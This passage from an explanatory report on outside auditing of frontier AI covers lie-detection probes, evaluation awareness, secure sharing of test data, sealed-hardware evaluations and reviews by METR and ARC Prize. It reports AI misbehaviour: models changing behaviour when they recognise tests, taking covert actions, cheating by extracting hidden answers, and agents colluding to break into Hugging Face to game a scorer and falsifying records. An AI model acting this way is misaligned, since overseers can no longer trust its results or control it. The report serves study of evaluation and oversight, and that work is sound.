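- **access:** from the model's final answer, through the scores or probabilities behind it, to its hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output)
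- **data:** the number of queries to the model
- **compute:** the size of the probe.

The first task was to estimate a model's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort cases into categories) with gaps of different sizes. Data and compute mattered most. Larger probes reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because an auditor who can see enough of the model's outputs can estimate the gap from those alone.

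In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes replaced the model's response to a query with its response to a different input, and the probe had to detect the replacements. Goyal and colleagues measured success with AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

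Probes that saw only the final answer had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of their size or how many queries they made. A false "yes" looks the same as a real one. Adding the score behind the answer raised AUROC by 0.08 on average, adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and adding the layer nearest the input raised it by another 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helped because it retains more information about which input the model had processed. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

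This result supports Casper and colleagues' warning that a developer can tamper with the answers auditors see. But the simulated developer was not very thorough, since it handed over the real internal values for the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues think faking many layers would be harder than changing one answer, but they say auditors would need a sophisticated probe and many samples to detect the faking.

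**Lies.** For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers took conversations in which the models had instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie if the model normally got the question right. The average AUROC scores were as follows:

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
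|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, 100 transcripts with access to one hidden layer were slightly more useful than 3,000 without it. Nearly all the gain came from that first layer, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Results differed widely between models, though. Probes that used only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model where more data could make up for the missing layers. A rule about access that works for one model may therefore be too strict or too lax for another.

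The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were absent from their training data, such as when a model denies knowing something because the user has stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, their average AUROC dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, two of the models' probes were no better than chance. More transcripts often made the problem worse, and deeper access sometimes did too. The probes had apparently learned features specific to one kind of lie, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive.

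This is the paper's most worrying result for a critic. A detector's score of 0.99 is weak evidence that it would catch lies nobody thought to include in the test, even though the score looks like excellent evidence that a model is honest. This applies whether the developer or an outsider built the detector. In a real audit, the auditor also lacks the answer key that Goyal and colleagues used to train and score their probes.

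The findings have other limits. Two of the three tasks used very small classifiers with five input features. The language models were open-weight, and the third task covered a single audit question. "Compute" meant the size of the probe, so the experiment does not show how much computing power an outsider would need to test a frontier model on long tasks. Better methods might also extract more information from the same access.

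Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and compute can sometimes substitute for each other, and that auditors and companies could negotiate over all three together. Charnock and colleagues say that different aspects of access do not appear to be substitutes. They give the example of backdoors, which remain very hard to find with black-box access even if the evaluator has the full training data. The experiments suggest that both views can be right. More queries help when the outputs contain the information the auditor needs, as with fairness gaps, but otherwise no number of queries will be enough.

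### Models that recognise a test

A clean test is weak evidence because the tester may have missed the input that would have revealed a problem. The model may also recognise that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and behave differently from how it would in real use.

A model's ability to recognise tests can undermine the sampling arithmetic. If a model recognised 99% of tests and always behaved well in those, only about 300 of 30,000 clean runs would be evidence of how it behaves in use. The highest failure rate consistent with those 300 runs is about 1%, not 1 in 10,000. The tester also could not tell from the results which 300 runs to count.

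Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators must now assume that evaluation awareness affects every black-box test. Evaluators who can read a model's chain of thought will notice when it mentions that it may be in a test, but a model can also recognise a test without writing this down. When Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model, it found such unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model put its awareness into words in only 0.8%.

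Apollo cites an experiment it ran with OpenAI on o3 as evidence that awareness of being tested affects behaviour. The researchers measured how often o3 took covert actions, concealing what it was doing. When they removed thoughts about being tested from its reasoning, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Anthropic also suppressed the internal signs of evaluation awareness in two of its models and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour.

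Apollo wants evaluators to have access to the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, activations, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. If a developer uses steering (changing a model's activations while it runs) to make the model treat a test as real, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it tests models for developers and would benefit from the access.

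There is good evidence that a model's awareness of being tested can distort the results, but the effect varies across models and tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not their output states that they are in a test. The distortion can go in either direction. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model may behave well because it detects that it is being watched, or badly because it detects that the simulation has no real consequences. If a critic shows a model misbehaving in an artificial scenario, the developer will probably raise the second possibility.

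Apollo's case for white-box access is weaker. The o3 experiment required control over the model's written reasoning, which goes beyond ordinary black-box access, but a developer could let evaluators edit that reasoning without showing them the model's weights or activations. Unspoken awareness, however, does not appear in the text, so Apollo is right that evaluators need some view of the internals to study it, or at least a tool that lets them alter the internals without seeing them.

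Seeing a model's internals may still mislead outsiders. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that what models represent internally about being in a test, what they write about it and how steering changes their behaviour do not always match. A signal in the activations therefore does not prove that awareness changed the outcome. Awareness detectors may also work poorly on new cases, as Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors did despite working very well on familiar ones. White-box access is probably necessary for a strong claim that a model is not concealing bad behaviour, but nobody has shown that it is sufficient.

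The argument is weaker for claims about what a model can do. A model that writes a working attack during a test can write one, whether or not it recognised the test. Test awareness matters here only when the model does badly, because it may be sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues' results suggest that evaluators should then ask for fine-tuning first.

Apollo also proposes that outsiders should normally get access equivalent to what the developer used for its own tests. This would help a critic even if white-box methods turn out to be unreliable. For example, a developer might report that its model still behaved well after steering had suppressed its awareness of being tested. A critic who can only prompt the model cannot check whether the steering worked, or whether a slightly different adjustment would have produced the opposite result.

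## Why do developers withhold evaluation data, and can it be shared safely?

Developers have good reasons to keep some evaluation data secret, but none of those reasons justifies withholding all of it. For example, publishing a test question about making a pathogen more infectious may be dangerous, but publishing the number of questions in the test is not. A developer that withholds both needs to justify each separately.

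### What each reason covers

The most serious worry is that published data would help somebody cause harm. McCaslin and colleagues give examples of dangerous details: how to acquire chemical or biological weapons, how to carry out critical parts of an attack, and little-known facts about particular pathogens. In a weapons test, these details appear mostly in the questions, the marking key and the transcripts. Records of successful jailbreaks are also sensitive, at least until the developer has fixed the weakness. The worry hardly applies to grading methods, human experts' scores or the margin of error. It is a reason not to publish the data, but not in itself a reason to refuse access to a vetted biologist.

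Trade secrets cover more of the evidence, including training data, training methods and sometimes the tools used in testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that outsiders may be unable to reproduce a test exactly if doing so would reveal a company's intellectual property or require infrastructure that the company cannot share securely. A rival can learn very little about how to build a model from a single score, although a long series of internal scores could show how fast the company is progressing. Developers can abuse the trade secret justification because they usually decide what counts as a secret and can easily classify an embarrassing result as one.

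The risk of theft is mainly a reason to guard a model's weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, which anyone who copies the weights avoids. Outside access has led to a leak before. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A rival can also imitate a model without its weights by training another model on many of its answers, which is called distillation. Developers therefore have grounds to limit bulk queries too, but the risk of theft is no reason to withhold scoring rules or scores.

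Even harmless test questions need protection, because they can leak into training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models, and another that found leaks inflate scores more in larger models. The risk of leaks justifies hiding the questions, the answers and any transcripts that quote them until the test's owner retires it. It also gives independent evaluators a reason to hide their questions from the developer.

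Customer privacy is a concern for records of real use, but testers write the questions for most pre-release evaluations, so those transcripts usually contain no customer data. Even for real use, a developer can report how often its monitors flagged conversations without publishing the conversations.

Finally, sharing takes staff time. The Frontier Model Forum says that thorough replication takes a lot of time and computing power. This is a fair objection to running a special version of a model for every critic who asks, but it doesn't justify leaving basic facts out of a report, since the testers had to know them to run the test. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample entries for their reporting standard and found that many of its requirements could be met in a few sentences.

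### The Access–Risk Matrix

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) sort the security risks more systematically. They wrote for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and consulted 39 experts, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and staff of frontier developers. Google supported the project.

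Their Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each of seven risks, and to weaponisation as a possible outcome. "High" means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access. "Medium" means that the access helps meaningfully, and "low" that its contribution is indirect or limited. The ratings for two kinds of access are:

| Risk | Evaluation data and results | Reading the model's internals |
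|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Not applicable | High |
| Rebuilding its capabilities from knowledge of how it was made | Medium | Medium |
| Tampering with the model | Low | Not applicable |
| Getting round its safeguards | Medium | Medium |
| Weaponisation | Low | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | High | High |
| Stolen login details | Medium | Medium |
| Access that continues after permission ends | Not applicable | Not applicable |

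Suppose the critic of the laboratory trial asks for its transcripts and scores. According to the matrix, nobody could use these to steal the model, and the main danger is that someone leaks them by mistake. To address this, the taskforce recommends fairly ordinary measures, such as security training, secure file handling and a duty to report leaks. If the critic asks to read the weights instead, theft becomes a high risk, and the taskforce recommends systems from which users cannot export anything, logs of every session and security screening of staff.

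The two "high" ratings for accidental exposure describe very different accidents. Leaked weights would let strangers run the model indefinitely, while a leaked scoring guide might only spoil a test. The matrix also puts all evaluation data in one row, so the number of questions in a test gets the same ratings as a transcript of a working attack. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical, but they conclude that evaluation data and ordinary querying carry the lowest overall risk of any kind of access. Their analysis gives little support to a developer that refuses to share any evaluation data on security grounds.

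### Sharing without publishing

A reviewer in a secure room reads the evidence on the developer's equipment and takes away only what the rules allow. Supervised remote access works the same way over a network, with logged sessions and credentials that expire automatically. Both methods protect almost any kind of evidence, but the reviewer must trust that the developer has provided complete and genuine files, and the public must trust the reviewer. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are the closest example at frontier developers, although their contracts affect what they can publish.

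An outsider can also analyse data without seeing them. The outsider writes the analysis using mock data, and the owner checks the code, runs it on the real data and returns only the result. EleutherAI, a research group, and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, showed that third parties could investigate a language model's non-public training data this way without revealing sensitive information. The demonstration used data held by EleutherAI, not by a frontier developer. The outsider still has to trust that the owner used the right data and ran the code as written.

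Developers already use tiered access for frontier models, giving vetted people more access than the public. Through Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, OpenAI vets security researchers and offers more permissive models to those who pass. This keeps dangerous abilities from most users while letting specialists run their own tests. However, the programme covers only cybersecurity, and it provides access to models, not to OpenAI's evaluation data. Critics also depend on OpenAI to vet them fairly.

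Delayed release suits information that becomes less dangerous with time. Security researchers commonly tell a software maker about a flaw and publish the details later, and a developer could do the same with jailbreaks it has fixed. Delay does little to make a pathogen recipe safer to publish, because the recipe stays dangerous. Critics also have to rely on the developer's claims until the data is released, as they did in the two days before Astra's release. A developer could reduce this problem by publishing a hash of the withheld files, a short code calculated from their contents, on the day of its decision. Critics could later use the hash to check that nobody had altered the files.

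Held-out test sets, such as the private part of FrontierMath, keep some or all questions secret. Readers must trust the owner that the questions are sound, and the errors in FrontierMath show that they may not be. The owner must also trust the developer with the questions, because sending them to a model on the developer's servers reveals them to the developer.

### Tests in sealed hardware

Sealed hardware addresses the problem by running the model and the test in a protected part of a computer that neither side can look into. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a version that also certifies which model and test produced the result:

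1. The protected environment starts up, and the hardware signs a record of the software running in it.
2. The developer and the evaluator check the signature and confirm that this is the software they agreed on.
3. The developer sends the encrypted model and the evaluator sends the encrypted test, which only the protected environment can decrypt.
4. The environment runs the test and releases one overall result.
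5. It publishes a certificate that ties this result to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.

If the developer also runs the released model in sealed hardware, users can check that its hash matches the tested model's. That would remove doubt about whether evaluators had tested an outdated checkpoint. But the certificate cannot show that the questions were good or the elicitation thorough, and a critic who gets only an overall score has no transcripts to check for mistakes.

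Everyone also has to trust the hardware vendor. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on several vendors' systems, so people can choose which certificate to believe. This makes a false result easier to detect but a leak more likely, since one compromised system is enough to expose the model or the questions.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, which they compressed to fit. The sealed test ran on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text), about 48 times the $0.12 it cost to run the uncompressed model unsealed on a graphics chip. Newer graphics chips can run sealed tests themselves, with much less overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found delays of roughly 21% to 30% on one Nvidia H100. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential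 Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown of 1% to 3% on the newer B200 with the right configuration, and 30% to 40% with standard settings. They work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, so independent confirmation would be useful.

In August 2026 Google announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own secret prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts. AVERI's staff could read the model's answers and graded them. OpenMined's *Secure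 Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AISI, which used an open model in place of Anthropic's own.

The Google pilot still required a lot of trust. Trask and colleagues, who include staff of Google and its partners, report that outsiders could not inspect all of Google's code or independently reproduce the operating system's builds. Google's own services also signed and verified the certificate. Sealed hardware is supposed to protect its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude. Here the cloud provider was Google, whose model was being tested, so AVERI had to partly trust the company it wanted to hide its questions from. Nothing suggests that Google abused this position, but the protection was weaker than "cryptographic guarantees" implies.

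The pilot also provides little evidence about the largest models. The model tested ran on a single graphics chip and was over a year old, as Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July 2025. Trask and colleagues leave larger models, which would need many linked chips, to future work. They think legal agreements and code review now hold back such tests more than computing costs do. They published no scores, so the public learned that the test was possible but not how well the model did.

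### What a good report makes checkable

Most critics will never enter a secure room or run a sealed test, so they depend on what the developer publishes. STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, has 28 criteria. These cover most of the points that the critic raised about the laboratory trial, and also call for an example question and a comparison with human experts or another baseline. A report earns full, half or no credit for each criterion.

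Developers can leave out hazardous details without losing credit if they give the details to an independent body and include its statement about them. They can also redact an example question instead of omitting it. In a sample from McCaslin and colleagues, the pathogen and the procedure are blacked out, but a reader can still see that the question asks for a detailed laboratory protocol rather than a single fact, and that it is of about average difficulty for the test.

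A report that meets the STREAM standard lets readers check whether the test was large enough, whether safeguards were on, and whether the conclusion follows from the scores. They still can't check whether the developer copied the scores correctly or whether the independent body looked carefully. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a report can meet the standard even if the test it describes was badly flawed.

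Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM, which they had helped to write, to three reports from spring 2025. None of the reports gave an example question, full details of the elicitation or concrete conditions that would overturn the conclusion. The authors sent their assessments to the companies for comment. Their sample is small and predates much of the current practice, but it shows how missing details can change what readers believe:

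- OpenAI reported that its o3 and o1 models both scored 59% on a virology test in which they chose a single answer. When the test's maker, SecureBio, used its recommended format, which requires every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier format had hidden the improvement.
- Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model beat them on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others.

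STREAM's first version does not cover trials with people or red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* estimates that benchmarks made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biological-risk evaluations but only 40% of Anthropic's. A perfect STREAM score would therefore leave much of Anthropic's evidence unexamined. Governments have not settled on a common format either. According to UK AISI, members of an international network of AI institutes could not agree on how flexible report templates for outside evaluators should be. The network's later guidance, NAAIMES (2026), focuses on automated evaluations.

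### A test with secret questions

The report on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, one of those Reed and colleagues examined, describes a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. It gives no example question, so readers cannot tell whether the test requires planning or only recalling facts.

Suppose another developer uses a secret test of the same length and publishes everything that STREAM asks for except the questions themselves. It decided beforehand that a score below 70% would rule out dangerous knowledge. The model gets 22 questions right, or 67%, and the developer declares the danger ruled out. The figures are invented, but a critic could use them like this:

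| What the developer publishes | What a critic can conclude |
|---|---|
| **Size and uncertainty:** 22 correct answers out of 33 | The 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 80%, so the model may well be above the threshold on questions of this kind. |
| **Human baseline:** ten virologists with internet access averaged 55% | The developer set its threshold above the experts' average, so even a model that beats most experts could pass as safe. |
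| **Elicitation:** one attempt per question with refusals switched on; the model refused six questions, which counted as wrong | If the model knew those six answers, it could have scored 28 out of 33, or 85%. |
| **Grading:** an AI grader disagreed with human graders on 10% of a sample of answers | About three of the 33 grades may be wrong. If all three should have been correct answers, the score rises to 76%. |

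None of this would help someone build a weapon. The developer can report the number of attempts, the tools and the refusals without publishing the exact prompts that got round its safeguards. Any one of the four objections is enough to dispute the claim that the test rules out the danger. Even together, they do not show that the model is dangerous, because the same interval and grading errors could also mean that the score overstates the model's knowledge.

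The critic also cannot tell whether the marking key is correct, whether the model saw the questions in training, or whether the questions concern the steps that actually stop people from making a weapon. A certificate from sealed hardware would confirm the score of 22 even if five entries in the marking key were wrong. To settle those points, an independent expert has to read the questions, and somebody has to search the training data for them. A virologist could read the questions in a secure room and publish how many of the 33 deal with a real obstacle, without revealing the obstacles.

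## What have outside tests and reviews found, and what did they change?

Since 2025, outsiders have run their own tests on frontier models, reviewed developers' risk reports and spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident. They often found real faults, but few of their findings led to a traceable change. The clearest correction to a developer's document concerned one sentence about a staff survey, and the reviewers published their review before the developer had made the correction.

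### When the outsider owns the test

ARC Prize, a foundation that builds AI benchmarks, published its scores for GPT-6 Astra on the day the model launched. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with human testers. ARC Prize wrote the games and the scoring rule, and it keeps some of the games private.

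ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the same model. They differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages what it remembers. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model selects. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own memory features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter harness, far above its best result with the Standard one.

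OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9% and mentions the harness only in a footnote. Its results table puts that score next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, both from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage also compared 99.9% with 7.8%.

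OpenAI had a reasonable argument for its choice of harness. Five weeks before the launch, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticized the official harness for discarding Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropping the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the same game repeatedly. When OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

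Which harness is better depends on the claim. The 99.9% figure is probably more useful for judging what a customer can get out of Astra. Measuring progress between models requires using the same harness for both. ARC Prize adds that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should manage with the Standard harness. It does not claim that Astra is such a system.

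ARC Prize will now report both scores, labelled. OpenAI had argued for settings like those in the second harness, but ARC Prize does not say the complaint prompted the change. Neither ARC Prize nor TNW reports that the lower score led OpenAI to change its claim or its release.

The test was expensive to run, even for ARC Prize, which owns it. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness, and the 12 results in its table cost about $358,500 altogether.

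### One set of runs, three answers

METR also ran its own test on GPT-5.6 Sol, but under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a setup guide, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR wanted to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time.

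The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it slipped code into its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
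| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, leaving out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust.

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts 20 long tasks. It solves six honestly, cheats on six and fails eight. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the tester leaves those attempts out, and 60% if cheating counts as success. If the developer's danger threshold is 50%, the model crosses it only when cheating counts as success.

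Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the work as instructed, but a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success measures how often the model gets the result by any means, but copying a hidden answer is little evidence that it could have written the program. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating avoids that choice, but in METR's case it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

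A developer could therefore publish any one of the three figures without misreporting any run. To challenge the figure, a critic needs to know the scoring rule and how many attempts it affected. The transcripts would also help, because people can disagree about what counts as cheating. METR suspects that the wording of its prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so a critic would want those too.

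METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement. METR based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Readers can see why METR distrusted its own measurement, but they cannot fully check the evidence it used instead.

METR's view of the model's misbehaviour is also hard to test from outside. METR found the cheating and concealment somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported them and would probably also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to hide it. Both inferences are plausible, but together they allow any record, good or bad, to be read as either reassuring or worrying. METR acknowledges that a traditional test before deployment cannot resolve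 this without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, and it understood informally that the review covered only confidentiality. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. The report mentions no change to the model or its safeguards.

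### Two developers test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, and they published their findings that August. Each company relaxed some external safeguards for the other's tests. A rival has the skill to run difficult tests and a commercial reason to look for faults, but tests that a company has refined on its own models may not suit a competitor's.

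OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, which kept their errors down but made them less useful. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while o3 behaved as well as the Claude models or better.

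OpenAI replied that GPT-5, which it had since released, had improved on several of these problems, and credited its training methods rather than Anthropic's tests. All the tested models were already available to the public, so the exercise came too late to affect the decisions to release them.

### Checking Anthropic's argument

Besides running tests to produce new evidence, outsiders can review whether a developer's existing evidence supports its conclusion. METR first did this for Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

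In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic called the risk of sabotage, meaning that the model acts on its own in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe, "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees but raises two major objections. Anthropic had looked for dangerous goals with artificial scenarios that the model may have recognised as tests, and it had provided very little evidence of what the model could not do. METR was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from Anthropic's assessment.

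METR also checked the five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version. Anthropic labelled four as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. One of the four contained no intellectual property but was commercially sensitive. METR thought that publishing the five passages would do Anthropic some harm and add little to the public's understanding of the risk, though Anthropic could have published part of one with little harm.

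The redactions mattered less than the private correspondence. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and METR dropped or softened some objections as a result. For example, METR had wanted more analysis of why Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models did. METR withdrew this objection after Anthropic explained the cause privately, so readers cannot judge the explanation.

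The correspondence could also count against Anthropic. Anthropic told METR that an experiment on secret side tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

METR's agreement depended partly on the weeks of public use without a major incident. METR says it would have been less confident without this evidence, which someone deciding whether to release the model would not have had.

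### A survey of 16 employees

METR disagreed more sharply with another Anthropic document, the February 2026 Risk Report. In one section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. Because the model had achieved top scores on most of the relevant tests, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

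METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several weaknesses in the survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 45%, they would have chosen that answer, and the result would have looked unanimous. The survey also included a statement that it would help rule the dangerous capability in or out, and a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see".

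Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic went back to those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly said so. METR learned this from private correspondence, so a critic with only the published report could not have found the mistake.

METR (2026) writes that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field. A critic challenging a release could similarly argue that the developer may be right about the risk but has not shown it. The natural remedy would then be better evidence before the decision, not necessarily a ban.

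METR expected Anthropic to correct its summary of the survey, and wrote a second version of the review on that assumption. Anthropic redacted nothing from either version, but it had the right to veto publication. METR wants to limit that right to redactions in future. The review took nine weeks from the first shared documents to publication. METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report.

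### Looking inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, dated 19 May 2026, assesses models that companies were using internally from 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR tested their most capable internal models and received non-public information about how the companies used them.

Its main conclusion was that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment". METR's *Progress Report* (2026) uses this term for a group of agents that runs autonomously without people knowing. This is a claim only about what could have happened, but it raises a question about internal use that tests of a finished public model cannot answer.

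METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence it disclosed, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR vouches that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. This is more informative than a redaction alone because someone who has seen the missing material says whether it matters, though the public still has to trust METR's judgement.

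METR takes no payment for such work, although companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to its page *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. The page also lists a second exercise for August to October 2026. The first exercise led at least to more assessment, but in its summaries METR does not credit it with changing any company's models or safeguards.

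### Six days at OpenAI

According to Goyal and colleagues, two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the only external investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

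The investigators agreed with OpenAI to examine seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and how they collaborated. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the evaluation itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training.

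The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice, for six days in total. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they got nearly 1,200, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. Each return visit led them to expand and revise the report significantly.

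They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. They could therefore study what the agents had done but not test whether that model would do it again under different conditions. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and received transcripts with the raw chain of thought. Because there was so much material, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though about 5% of the agents in the incident were instances of that model. They found no case of Sol lying in its analysis but were not confident that they would have noticed.

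The investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated with each other and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked so that they could cheat it. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record in small experiments, which gives evaluators another reason not to rely on transcripts alone.

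OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the work. It removed some details of how the main model was trained and used, and the investigators marked the omission. After OpenAI gave broader feedback, the investigators also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They say OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, but readers cannot see the draft from before those edits.

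OpenAI based its own report partly on the investigation, but the investigators did not see that report before publication. OpenAI had already slowed its frontier development when the two reports came out, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), so their publication cannot have caused the slowdown. OpenAI also built a new test of whether a model stays within its permitted scope when given a difficult or impossible task. It says the incident informed this test but does not mention the outside investigators.

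METR wants future investigations to go further and trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

### What public access has achieved

Some outsiders have carried out tests and reviews without any agreement with the developer. METR has tested models from DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement. In the clearest case where public access may have changed a claim, a journalist needed only saved copies of a web page.

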